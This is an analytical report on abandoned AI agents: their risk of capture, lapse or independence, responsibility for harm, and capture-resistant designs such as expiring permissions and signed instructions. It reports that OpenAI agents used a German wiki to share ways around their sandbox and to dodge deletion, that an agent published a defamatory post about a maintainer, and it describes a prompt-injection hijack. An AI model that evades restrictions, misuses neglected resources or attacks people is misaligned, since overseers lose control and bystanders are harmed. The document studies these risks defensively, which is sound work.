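Running the planted code, unlike running an agent, uses up nothing the scavengers could sell. Every newsletter the hobbyist's agent writes reduces the credit the captor could resell. Keeping an agent running makes sense when it brings in more value than it uses, for example if it has paying customers or thousands of readers. It also makes sense when the agent has useful access inside a company and would be missed if it stopped. A captor who wanted to keep that access would probably let the agent go on answering customers while they copied the database.

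Captors probably drain most of the small agents they capture, and keep running a smaller number of valuable ones. No study has followed captured agents to see what happened to them, and the comparison with domains and stolen keys can't replace one.

### Agents that nobody wants

If captors choose targets by value, the chance of capture varies greatly between abandoned agents. Silver.inc's customers didn't need any particular server, and Cohen and Fogel say that requiring a login is enough to stop opportunistic thieves of this kind. Easier targets and free trial credits are plentiful, which partly protects an obscure agent with a password and $50 of credit.

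Having little of value protects an abandoned agent less against automated theft than against someone taking control of it and directing it, which is the kind of capture the argument depends on. A program that tests keys has no reason to skip those that give access to little of value. Directing an agent takes a person's time, and a person will target a company's agent or a full wallet before an agent that runs a newsletter about synthesisers.

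An agent with free hosting, a free model and an empty wallet is the least attractive target. It has no credit to resell and no balance to steal, and the captor could open the same free accounts in a few minutes. It also has almost no bills, so it is one of the agents most likely to still be running a year after its operator leaves. The average speed at which thieves use stolen keys is very weak evidence about whether such an agent would be captured quickly.

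An abandoned agent with no money is also far from independent, because it can't pay for a replacement if a free service closes. To become independent it would have to earn and save money, which would make it more valuable to a thief. If it kept its savings in an Ethereum wallet, anyone could watch the balance grow. If thieves choose targets by value, the capture argument is therefore weaker for poor agents and stronger for agents that start to succeed, provided that a thief can get the key.

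## Which comes first: capture, lapse or independence

Thieves may not target a poor agent until it starts to save money, and by then it may have lapsed or become independent. The capture argument holds only if capture usually happens before independence.

Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, in which several kinds of event are possible and the question is which happens first. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) gives the example of burn patients who may catch an infection in hospital. A patient who goes home can still catch it, but under completely different circumstances. Likewise, a stranger who registers the newsletter's domain after the agent has stopped running hasn't captured a working agent.

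Each event has a daily rate, which applies only while none of the events has happened yet. A rate of 1/30 means roughly a 3% chance each day, and an average wait of 30 days if nothing else happens first. A rate of 1 means an average wait of one day. Let $c$ be the rate of capture, $d$ the rate of lapse and $i$ the rate of independence. If these stay constant, the chance that nothing has happened by day $t$ is $e^{-(c+d+i)t}$. The chance that capture comes first is the sum, over all times, of the chance that nothing has happened so far and capture happens then:

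$$P(\text{capture first})=\int_0^\infty c\,e^{-(c+d+i)t}\,dt=\frac{c}{c+d+i}.$$

In *Understanding competing risks*, Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011) describe the same process in two steps. The sum of the rates determines when the first event happens, and their relative sizes determine which event it is.

Often nobody can capture the agent until some resource becomes exposed on day $T$. The agent must then get through $T$ days without lapsing or becoming independent, so the chance of capture is

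$$P(\text{capture first})=e^{-(d+i)T}\,\frac{c}{c+d+i}.$$

### Three versions of the example agent

Every rate here is an assumption. In all three versions, a captor needs one day on average after exposure ($c=1$), and the agent would need 1,000 days on average to reach independence ($i=1/1000$). The second figure is generous to the agent, since nobody has shown an agent reaching independence.

In the first version, the hobbyist chose an expensive model, so the agent lapses after 30 days on average ($d=1/30$). The hobbyist also left the model key in a public folder, where thieves can find it from the first day. The second version is the same except that nothing is exposed for the first 400 days, which is roughly how long a domain renewed just before the hobbyist left would take to expire and become available to others. The third version has the same 400-day delay, but the agent uses a cheap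 model and a free server and lasts 1,000 days on average ($d=1/1000$).

| Version | Average time to lapse | Exposure | Capture first | Lapse first | Independence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, exposed key | 30 days | Day 0 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Short-lived, nothing exposed at first | 30 days | Day 400 | About one in a million | 97% | 3% |
| Long-lived, nothing exposed at first | 1,000 days | Day 400 | 45% | 28% | 28% |

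In the first version, the thief has only a model key and drains the agent without changing its goals, so the result supports the capture argument less than it seems to. In the second, unpaid bills stop nearly every agent, and theft plays no part. In the third, more than a quarter of the agents become independent, even though a thief would need only a day to capture one after exposure.

That last figure depends heavily on the generous value of $i$. If $i$ were 1/100,000, independence would come first in about 0.3% of cases. The lower rate is probably more realistic for an agent that nobody has asked to earn money or move between servers.

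The next table keeps the long-lived agent's other rates and varies the two waits. It gives the chance that capture comes first.

| Days until exposure | Captor then needs a minute on average | A day | A month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 82% | 82% | 77% |
| 400 | 45% | 45% | 42% |
| 800 | 20% | 20% | 19% |

For this agent, the time until it is exposed matters far more than the captor's speed afterwards. Speed matters more if the agent is short-lived and exposed from the start. In the first version, capture would come first only 49% of the time if the captor needed a month on average instead of a day.

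A leak can have a rate of its own. If leaks happen at a daily rate $h$, the agent has to leak something before it lapses or becomes independent, and then a captor has to act on the leak in time:

$$P(\text{capture first})=\frac{h}{h+d+i}\times\frac{c}{c+d+i}.$$

With a leak rate of about 1% a month (1/3000 a day), capture comes first for about 14% of the long-lived agents and 1% of the short-lived ones.

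### One bill for the domain and the server

The formula with a delay treats exposure and lapse as unrelated, but a single unpaid bill can cause both. Suppose the hobbyist's card pays for the server and automatically renews the domain. When the card expires, the hosting company will probably shut the server down within weeks. The domain stays registered until its renewal date and becomes available some weeks after that. By then the agent is no longer running, so even a drop-catching service that registers the domain in the first second is too late to capture it.

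If $q$ is the chance that whatever exposes a resource has already stopped the agent, the chance of capture is multiplied by $1-q$. With $q=80\%$, the chance of capture in the third version falls from 45% to 9%. The chance of lapse rises to 63% and the chance of independence stays at 28%, so a shared bill doesn't make a rogue agent more likely.

$q$ is much lower if the domain and server are billed separately. The hobbyist may have renewed the domain by hand while the server was charged to a card that was valid for three more years, or the server may have been free. A leaked key doesn't stop the agent by itself either.

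### Rates that depend on one another

An agent's savings can raise both its capture rate $c$ and its independence rate $i$. Suppose a moderately exposed agent has $c=1/100$, $i=1/1000$ and a lapse rate of $d=1/30$. Capture comes first 23% of the time and independence 2.3%. If savings double both $c$ and $i$, these shares rise to 36% and 3.6%, because both rates have grown relative to $d$. The capture rate would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel out a doubling of $i$. Thieves' preference for richer agents therefore strengthens the capture argument only if savings raise $c$ much faster than they raise $i$.

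The agent's prospects may also change suddenly. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn user's claim that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, enough to run the newsletter agent for about a year. Even if such weeks are rare, a constant rate of becoming independent poorly describes an agent that has just had one.

An agent that is made more secure can still become more likely to be captured if it is also made less likely to lapse. Allignol and colleagues point out that a medical treatment can lower the rates of two events and still make one of them more likely, if it lowers the other rate by more. Suppose the hobbyist puts a password on the control page before leaving, which halves the capture rate $c$ from 0.05 to 0.025, and moves the agent to free hosting and a free model, which cuts the lapse rate $d$ from 1/30 to 1/1000. The chance of capture rises from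 59% to 93% because the agent now keeps running long enough for somebody to break in. The chance of independence also rises, from 1.2% to 3.7%.

Draining leaves the agent running but changes the later rates. In the first version, the thief's spending might cut the agent's expected remaining life from 30 days to ten. It would then have about a 1% chance of reaching independence before it lapses, which makes the overall chance about 1% as well. The overall chance would be 0.1% if the theft of the key were counted as the final outcome, and 3% if there were no thieves. Draining therefore lowers the chance of independence in this example, but by much less than one might infer from the 97% figure.

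The claim that thieves prevent rogue agents implies that there would be more of them without thieves, and a record of first events can't establish that. Putter and colleagues trace the same difficulty back to the 18th century, when Bernoulli studied how eradicating smallpox would change death rates. Critics objected that removing one cause of death may change the risk from the others. The times and types of first events don't show whether the risks are independent of each other. Removing the thieves would produce many more independent agents than the observed rate of independence suggests if thieves mostly took agents that were about to become independent, but hardly any if they mostly took agents with no prospect of it.

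### Differences between agents

Suppose 1,000 people each abandon an agent on the same day. Of the agents, 900 are short-lived and 100 are long-lived, with the same rates as before and nothing exposed for 400 days. At first, about 3% lapse each day. By day 100, about 29 short-lived agents and 82 long-lived ones remain. By day 400, about 45 agents are left, almost certainly all long-lived, and they lapse at 0.1% a day. The lapse rate falls because long-lived agents make up a growing share of those left, even though no individual agent becomes sturdier. The long-lived tenth of the group accounts for about half of all the agents that become independent.

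In medical trials, a rate measured at any point describes only the people who have survived until then, and a treatment that helps people survive changes who those people are (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025, *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*). Studying only agents that had been abandoned for a year would therefore reveal little about newly abandoned ones, and vice versa.

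Averaging capture rates across agents can be even more misleading. Suppose one exposed agent in five attracts a captor after one day on average, nobody ever tries to capture the other four, and all five lapse after 30 days on average. Capture then comes first for about 19% of agents, but putting the average rate of 0.2 captures per day into the formula gives about 85%. About 20% of expired domains are registered by anybody, which suggests that differences this large between agents are plausible.

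### After the first event

The formula also treats each event as final. When later events matter, Putter and colleagues recommend multi-state models, which have a separate rate for every move between conditions, such as from abandoned to captured and from captured back to abandoned.

A captor can also abandon an agent, as the hobbyist did. Suppose the control page in the first version is open, and half of the captors who take over later forget about the agent and leave it running. If the page stays open, somebody else soon takes over, and the agent's chance of ever becoming independent rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. But if each of these forgetful captors first closed the page and moved the agent to cheap, durable hosting, the agent would start again as the long-lived version with a 400-day delay, and its overall chance of independence would be about 13%.

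Some lapses are reversible too. If the newsletter agent stops because its model credit has run out, anyone who adds credit while the server is still up can restart it. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a more extreme case: an agent on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty and resumes when somebody adds funds, perhaps decades later. They predict bounty markets in which people recapture ownerless agents by funding them or replacing their keys. The paper is a speculative design based on a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it is evidence only that such a system is conceivable.

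Independence may not last either. According to Qu and colleagues, most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in a platform's rules could end that income. A study that counted an agent as independent after one profitable month would overestimate $i$.

### Data that could replace the assumed rates

For each abandoned agent, a study would need to record when its operator last attended to it, when each resource became exposed, and when the agent was captured, lapsed or became independent. The records should continue after the first of these outcomes. They would also need to include the grade of any capture, the cause of any lapse, and what money, hosting and access the agent had.

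Arrakis's figures on dormant company agents don't include these dates. According to Help Net Security, Arrakis found at least one "exposure" in 82% of the agents it examined, but it also uses that term for problems such as excessive permissions, which don't let a stranger in by themselves. The unsecured triggers it found are closer to the model's definition of exposure, though a stranger may still have to find a trigger's web address.

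Researchers can estimate a constant daily rate for each outcome by dividing the number of times it occurs by the total number of days agents were at risk. Suppose they follow 100 exposed agents for ten weeks and see 10 captures, 60 lapses and two cases of independence, with 28 agents still running at the end. If the agents were at risk for 4,000 days in total, the daily rates are 0.0025 for capture, 0.015 for lapse and 0.0005 for independence. Dividing the capture rate by the sum of the three rates gives a 14% chance that capture comes first. The raw share of agents captured, 10%, is too low an estimate because captors may still take some of the remaining 28.

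Treating lapsed agents as if they had merely dropped out of view would make a Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of capture too high. Putter and colleagues show this with data on 329 men with HIV, whose first event could be either AIDS or the appearance of a more dangerous form of the virus. After 13 years, this method put the chances at 57% and 50%, which add up to more than 100%. The correct estimates were 41% and 38%. With any constant capture rate above zero, the same mistake would eventually put an abandoned agent's chance of capture at 100%. The idea that somebody always takes an unguarded resource in the end involves a similar mistake, because the agent may not be running by then.

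Researchers could measure some of the rates by setting up decoy agents with small balances, exposing different parts of them and leaving them alone. Decoys would show how quickly captors arrive and what they do, but not how long real agents go before something becomes exposed. Hosting and model companies could study real agents more easily because they can see when a person last logged in and whether the agent kept running afterwards. However, they couldn't tell whether that person was still reading what the agent produced, such as a newsletter.

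## Whether capture turns a rogue agent into human misuse

Capture turns some abandoned agents into criminals' tools, but others keep their old aims, and some captors aren't criminals or aren't human. The capture argument is therefore only partly right that if a thief reaches an abandoned agent before it can support itself, the remaining danger is human misuse. Where that is true, police and security staff would know roughly what they were dealing with.

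### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study AI risk often sort it into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe *misuse* as people using AI unethically, with the clearest cases being those where they intend harm. An *accident* is harm from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that these two categories leave out *structural* risk, in which a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives so that harm becomes more likely, even if every system works as designed and nobody intends harm.

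The categories suggest different remedies. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or incentives, or cutting off their access to the technology. Preventing accidents means making engineers more careful or more competent. Structural risk stays about the same after any one person changes their behaviour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of structural risk is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A more cautious engineer might have left the braking on, but the pressure to switch it off would have remained.

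In this scheme, harm that an abandoned agent does by itself is an accident. Under the capture argument, a thief who takes over the agent turns what would have been an accident into misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, similarly treats hijacking as one of two types of misuse. In the other, criminals set up their own agents instead of taking over agents that other people operate. In one hijacking, attackers hid instructions in a website that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's code and login details.

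Somebody who steers an abandoned agent into a theft clearly counts as a hijacker. But Gardhouse and colleagues classify what attackers do, and they don't claim that everything an agent does after it is hijacked is misuse.

### The case for calling it misuse

Suppose a captor takes over the hobbyist's newsletter agent and has it advertise synthesisers that don't exist. A person has chosen the aim, and the motive is money. The captor has to collect payments from the victims, which the police can try to trace. Fear of prison may deter the captor, and a similar fear may explain why most of the money taken from Grok's wallet was returned.

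Capture may also add very little crime, since the captor could have done much the same with their own agent. It leaves one fewer agent running with nobody in charge. A captor who can rewrite the agent can also switch it off, which nobody could do before.

This argument is good for a small agent whose captor takes possession of it and pays attention to it, but weaker for an agent with valuable access. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a criminal who hijacked an agent inside an AI company could use it as a trusted insider to steal the company's models and code. If the company had forgotten about that agent, the agent would probably have done less harm left alone, so capture can make the problem worse even when the result counts as human misuse.

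### Thieves who leave the agent's aims alone

Draining an agent doesn't give it a new aim. Suppose a thief copies the newsletter's model key and sells it to a spammer, and in the same week the agent publishes a false story that a local dealer sells stolen synthesisers. The spam is misuse, but the false story is an accident, because neither the thief nor the hobbyist wanted it, and the thief probably doesn't know that the newsletter exists.

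A thief who uses up an agent's credit makes a rogue agent less likely by shortening the time the agent can run. An unpaid bill has the same effect without putting a human in charge, so the shorter run is not evidence of human control.

Classifying each harmful act is more accurate than classifying the agent. If a captor sends one message that moves the tips to another wallet and never writes again, the theft is misuse, but any harm the agent does the following week is as much an accident as it would have been before the theft. The same applies if an intruder takes over the server to mine cryptocurrency and ignores the newsletter. If captors just drain the funds of most of the small agents they take, as seems likely, most captured agents keep pursuing their original aims until something they depend on lapses.

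### Captors who leave the decisions to the agent

A captor who chooses an agent's aim may still leave nearly everything else to the agent. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec ran a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack agent connected to it and sent its full instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the agent was meant to find new targets, steal databases and login details, and mine cryptocurrency, all using hijacked models whose owners paid for the computing. Its instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval.

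If each step took ten seconds, 100,000 steps would take about twelve days. The newsletter agent has 48 heartbeats a day, so it would need nearly six years to take as many turns.

The makers of this agent run it on strangers' models and don't seem to capture other people's agents. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes the agent as recruiting other agents, but the decoy it found was set up to look like a model service. Still, someone who took over an abandoned agent could give it the same kind of instructions.

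As far as blame goes, this seems to be plain misuse, since people chose to steal and set up a machine to do it. They are to blame even if they never learn who the victims are, much as an arsonist is to blame for whichever houses the fire reaches. But calling something misuse was reassuring partly because the police could end it by catching the criminal, and arresting these makers might not stop their agent. TechRadar quotes Symantec's view that each break-in could fund the next. If the makers went to prison or lost interest, they might leave behind an agent built to steal, spread and run at other people's expense. That agent would be much closer to independence than one that writes a newsletter about synthesisers. A captor can therefore make a harmless abandoned agent dangerous and then abandon it again.

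Nobody has shown that the Skynet agent can do all this. The honeypot recorded the agent's instructions without carrying them out, so they are evidence of what its makers wanted, but not of how many steps such an agent completes before it fails. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that count includes all outside traffic, most of it from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for settings files. Symantec didn't report how many attackers were involved or how many victims this agent had, according to TechRadar.

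### AI captors

A captor could also be another AI agent. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI took over much of DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The researchers who discovered this think OpenAI had given the agents hard research questions and let them read the web but not post on it. The agents used the wiki as a message board to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

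According to tbreak (2026), the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. DseWiki's moderator noticed spam on 2 June, and by 16 June there had been thousands of edits within a week, Business Today (2026) reports. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter put the total at more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names over six weeks. By either count, the agents made several hundred changes a day on average, while one person deleted pages by hand in the evenings. One agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and told the others to look for a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

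Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators all found the agents had used more than ten other sites, with individual counts of 18 and 23. The sites included a wiki for a high-school chemistry course and a twenty-year-old hobby site about text-editing software.

These agents took over a website rather than another agent. But their behaviour suggests that an agent may use any neglected resource that helps it finish its task, and an abandoned agent's model key could be one. Researchers have shown one agent hijacking others on a testbed. If another agent hijacked the newsletter agent, no human would have chosen the theft, and one undirected agent would have replaced another.

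Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters that responsibility lies with "the people and organizations behind" the agents. That is reasonable, and OpenAI seems to have been able to stop them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity ended abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. But a company can be responsible for an act that nobody there chose. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that the AI failed to follow human intentions, which is an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms.

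Capture would be worse if the captor were itself an abandoned agent, because no company could switch it off and each capture would give it more money or computing power. This would bring the captor closer to independence, whereas the capture argument assumes that captures keep agents from becoming independent. Estimates of how often captors prevent rogue agents should therefore exclude captures by other agents. There appears to be no public record of an agent capturing an abandoned one outside a test, so this correction is probably small for now.

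### Researchers and police

Sekoia's researchers and the U.S. Department of Justice both took control of the PlugX worm without its operator's permission. Somebody who took over an abandoned agent in the same way would be its captor, but the result would be neither human misuse nor rogue AI. A reader of the newsletter might also steer the agent into correcting a mistake about a synthesiser, which hardly counts as misuse.

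These cases make the conclusion less accurate, but they add little reason to worry about rogue agents, because a researcher or police officer will usually want to switch the agent off. The exception is a researcher who keeps it running to see what it does, and if that researcher then moved to another project, the agent would be abandoned again.

### Telling direction from autonomy

The police can catch an agent's captor only if they can tell that the agent has one. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small code improvement to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Willison reported on 12 February that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

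Nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh asked people who used OpenClaw to check whether it was theirs. Six days after the post, someone anonymously claimed to be the operator. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they called it a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. They said they rarely wrote more than ten words at a time to the agent, often telling it to respond without asking them, and that they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. After complaints came in, they told the agent to be more professional and left it running.

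In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The attack drew on more research than a person could have done in the time, and the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be less likely to do. But nobody has verified the operator's identity or story, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any point.

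Shambaugh also found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), an earlier post in the same series, he treats this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software did the work, but much weaker evidence about who chose the target. Let $D$ be the possibility that somebody directed the attack and $A$ the possibility that the agent chose it. Evidence $E$ changes the odds between them by the rule

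$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid A)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(A)}.$$

An OpenClaw agent works through the night whether or not somebody has told it whom to attack, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The operator's denial barely changes them either. If every innocent operator would deny giving the order, and nine in ten guilty ones would too, a denial lowers the odds of guilt only from 1:4 to 0.9:4.

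Even the operator may not know where some of the agent's behaviour came from. The file that set its personality included instructions not to back down and to champion free speech, and the operator said they didn't know when those lines had appeared. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, so the agent may have added the lines itself. In that case there would be no clear distinction between what the operator asked for and what the agent came up with.

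An abandoned agent would be harder to investigate. If the newsletter libelled a dealer, the cause could be the hobbyist's old instructions, a captor's message, text on a web page or the agent's own mistake. The hobbyist is not there to explain, and a captor has good reason to stay quiet. Server logs might show the cause, but a captor who controls the server can delete them. The model company may have records of what the agent read and wrote, though MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company saw everything.

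Capture can also hide who controls the agent, because the server and the model account are in the hobbyist's name. Investigators who trace the agent will find the hobbyist first. According to Help Net Security, the makers of the Skynet agent run it on strangers' models, which keeps them anonymous and saves them money. This weakens the claim that misuse is easier to deal with because criminals can be caught.

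Outsiders face the same difficulty with whole groups of agents. Investigators linked the DseWiki agents to OpenAI partly because about half of them used names that suggested OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen such names. Server records and visits by OpenAI employees were better evidence, and the company eventually confirmed the link. Volunteers have since found signs of agents on other sites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that most of these have not been traced to any company. The volunteers can read what the agents posted but can't tell who was running them.

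### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the dealer loses customers because of the false story and wants compensation. At least four parties might have some responsibility.

| Party | Possible responsibility | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Leaving the agent running with working accounts and no end date | May be dead, anonymous or unaware that it still runs |
| Captor | The break-in, and whatever they told the agent to do | Hard to find, and may not have chosen this act |
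| Hosting company | Keeping the server up after somebody complains | Usually can't tell what the agent is for until then |
| Model company | Supplying the model, and acting on signs of abuse | May see only part of what the agent does |

Whether the captor is to blame depends on what they did. A captor who ordered the story is responsible for it. One who only copied the model key committed a theft, but it would be odd to hold them responsible for a newsletter they had never read. A captor who controlled the server and ignored the newsletter is somewhere in between, since they could have stopped it and didn't.

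The operator is easier to identify if they used their own name. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that keep acting after the organisation that first deployed them believes it has retired them. Others can still trace these agents to the organisation, although nobody there oversees them any more. If a captor took over such an agent, its acts would still appear to be the organisation's. Reid and colleagues also point out that no central body on the open internet has the authority to shut agents down everywhere they run.

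We can reasonably expect a company to know which agents it has left running, but it is harder to say how much responsibility a hobbyist has to strangers after abandoning a newsletter agent. A court would probably ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and an operator who gave an agent a mailbox, a publishing account and no end date would have some trouble arguing that it wasn't. It is less clear whether the operator should also be held responsible for what a thief later did with the agent, and that may depend on whether the operator left the control page open.

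The EU's AI Act helps only partly. Its strictest duties apply to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. According to Nolan, the European Commission received a report from OpenAI about DseWiki but would not say when, and no American law required OpenAI to disclose it. Such reporting could expose a large incident, but the dealer's lost customers would probably be too small a matter to report. The Act also doesn't set out who should compensate him.

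Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which a newsletter is unlikely to be. Those duties have also been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Where they apply, whoever deploys an agent must monitor it and keep logs, which an operator who has left does not do. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a more general "problem of many hands", in which so many parties build and run an agent that responsibility becomes fragmented. They think model companies have the most power to prevent misuse, because they decide who can use a model and with what safeguards.

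People harmed by an agent tend to have to deal with the damage themselves, even when it has a rich operator, and if the agent is abandoned there may be nobody to compensate them. DseWiki's moderator spent tens of hours cleaning up, and Leitner said in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unapproved edits and millions of automated requests, and that their queries may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports the foundation's complaint that the burden was falling on everyone except the AI companies. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* reports that the foundation's product chief said companies that profit from agents must help repair the damage.

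Setting up an agent takes an afternoon, leaving it running costs the operator almost nothing, and other people bear most of the harm. Arresting the thief who copied the newsletter's key would not change any of this, and another thief could use the next key that leaks.

Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to responsible owners, and that would give duties to the platforms they use. The Wikimedia Foundation asks for something similar, so that site owners can recognise agents and choose how to deal with them. Such rules would help with an agent like MJ Rathbun, which had a hidden operator. They would help less after a capture, because the register would list the hobbyist as the owner while somebody else gave the orders. Still, the dealer would know whom to contact, and a hobbyist who had forgotten the agent might learn that it was still running.

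## Agent designs that resist capture

Before leaving an agent, an operator can make it harder to capture. Some precautions make the agent stop soon after the operator goes. Others keep it running where thieves can't reach it, and often nobody else can either. Four designs cover most of these precautions: expiring permissions, signed instructions, keys sealed inside a processor, and copies spread over many hosts.

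### Permission that runs out

Suppose the hobbyist allows the newsletter agent to run for only 30 days at a time. The arrangement could work like this:

1. The hobbyist issues a permission with an end date. The agent's model key and mailbox login expire on the same date.
2. A week before the end date, the hobbyist gets a reminder.
3. If the hobbyist confirms, the permission and the credentials last another 30 days.
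4. If nobody confirms, the credentials stop working on the end date and the agent stops with them.

Something outside the agent has to enforce the date. If the date is only a line in a file on the server, an intruder or an agent with shell access can edit it. A model company can enforce it by refusing the key after the date passes. Renewal also has to require something the agent doesn't have, such as a code on the hobbyist's phone. An agent like the ones at Northeastern, which logged themselves back in to their email, might well click a renewal link in its own mailbox.

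In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a recurring task that a user creates during a session runs one last time after seven days and then deletes itself, so the user has to create it again to keep it. But Anthropic also offers cloud tasks, which run even when the user's computer is off, and recommends them for work that has to run reliably.

The drawback is that the agent also stops when its operator is ill and coming back. Let $N$ be the number of days between end dates, $w$ the number of days before each one in which the operator can renew, and $D$ the length of the illness in days. The agent stops if the illness covers a whole renewal window. If the illness begins on a random day, and the operator otherwise renews as soon as the reminder arrives, the chance of this is

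$$\frac{D-w}{N}$$

for illnesses between $w$ and $N+w$ days long. If the operator instead disappears for good on a random day, the agent runs for another $N/2+w$ days on average and $N+w$ at most. The table assumes a seven-day window and a two-week illness.

| Days between end dates | Average time the agent runs after the operator disappears | Longest time | Chance that the illness stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
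| 7 | 10 or 11 days | 14 days | 100% |
| 30 | 22 days | 37 days | 23% |
| 90 | 52 days | 97 days | 8% |
| 365 | 190 days | 372 days | 2% |

A stranger would have to wait seven to nine months on average to get the newsletter's domain, so a permission that expires after 90 days would nearly always stop the agent first. The expiry would give much less protection if a key was already public when the hobbyist left.

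If the newsletter stops by mistake, its readers miss an issue or two. It would be much worse if an agent that reminded a patient to take medicine stopped because the daughter who renewed it was in hospital. A second person could have the right to renew, but they would have to check that somebody was still looking after the agent. If they confirmed every month out of politeness, an abandoned agent would keep running, as it would with automatic payment. The agent could also stop in stages. It would lose its power to spend money on the end date but continue sending simple reminders for a few more weeks.

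Spending caps limit how much a captor can take. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) recommends them for agents connected to a wallet, and considers it reasonable for an agent to spend up to $100 a day without human confirmation. A daily cap works less well for an abandoned agent, because a captor can come back every day and empty a $3,000 wallet in a month without anybody noticing. A cap on total spending in each permission period would hold until somebody renewed the permission.

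Buterin also wrote a program that lets an agent read his messages and write to him, but requires his confirmation before it writes to anyone else. If the newsletter agent had used something similar, its first issue after the hobbyist left would never have gone out. But the agent would have kept paying for model calls to write issues nobody received, so an agent with a confirmation rule also needs an end date.

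Stopping an agent leaves its money in the wallet. If the wallet's key is in an ordinary file, a thief who gets into the server before the rent runs out can take the $20. To leave nothing worth stealing, the hobbyist would have to move the tips out regularly or use a wallet that pays its balance to a named person when the permission ends.

### Signed instructions

The strangers steered Ash and the other test agents mostly by sending messages. An agent that accepts only signed instructions would have ignored orders sent this way. The operator keeps a secret owner key, and the agent's software has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. Each order carries a signature calculated from the owner key and the order's text. The software checks the signature before the language model sees the order, and discards the order if the check fails. Each order also needs a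 serial number, so that the software can reject an old order that a stranger has copied and sent again.

Triggers can work the same way. If the webhooks Arrakis found had required a signature, knowing their addresses would not have been enough to start an agent.

A captor can get around signatures in two ways. The newsletter agent has to read unsigned text, such as synthesiser listings and letters from readers, and the model may treat an instruction planted there as an order. An intruder on the server can also replace the public key with their own, so that the agent accepts the intruder's orders and rejects the hobbyist's.

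The agent also rejects the hobbyist's orders if they lose the owner key. It keeps following the last orders it accepted, and nobody can give it a new one, even an order to stop. The hosting company can still switch off the server, but the hobbyist would have to prove the account was theirs. If the hobbyist has died, somebody else would have to know the server existed.

Having several keys reduces this risk. Suppose there are three and any two can sign an order. If each key has an independent chance $p$ of getting lost in a year, the operator loses control with probability

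$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

With $p=10\%$, this is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single key. The same formula gives the chance that thieves get enough keys to sign an order, which is 0.7% if each key has a 5% chance of being stolen. The benefit depends on different people holding the keys. If the hobbyist keeps all three in one desk, a single fire or burglary could take them all.

### Keys that no person holds

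A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. If an agent's keys are created there and never leave, neither the operator nor a thief who breaks into the host can copy them. The processor can also sign a certificate identifying the program inside, so outsiders can check that it matches the published code.

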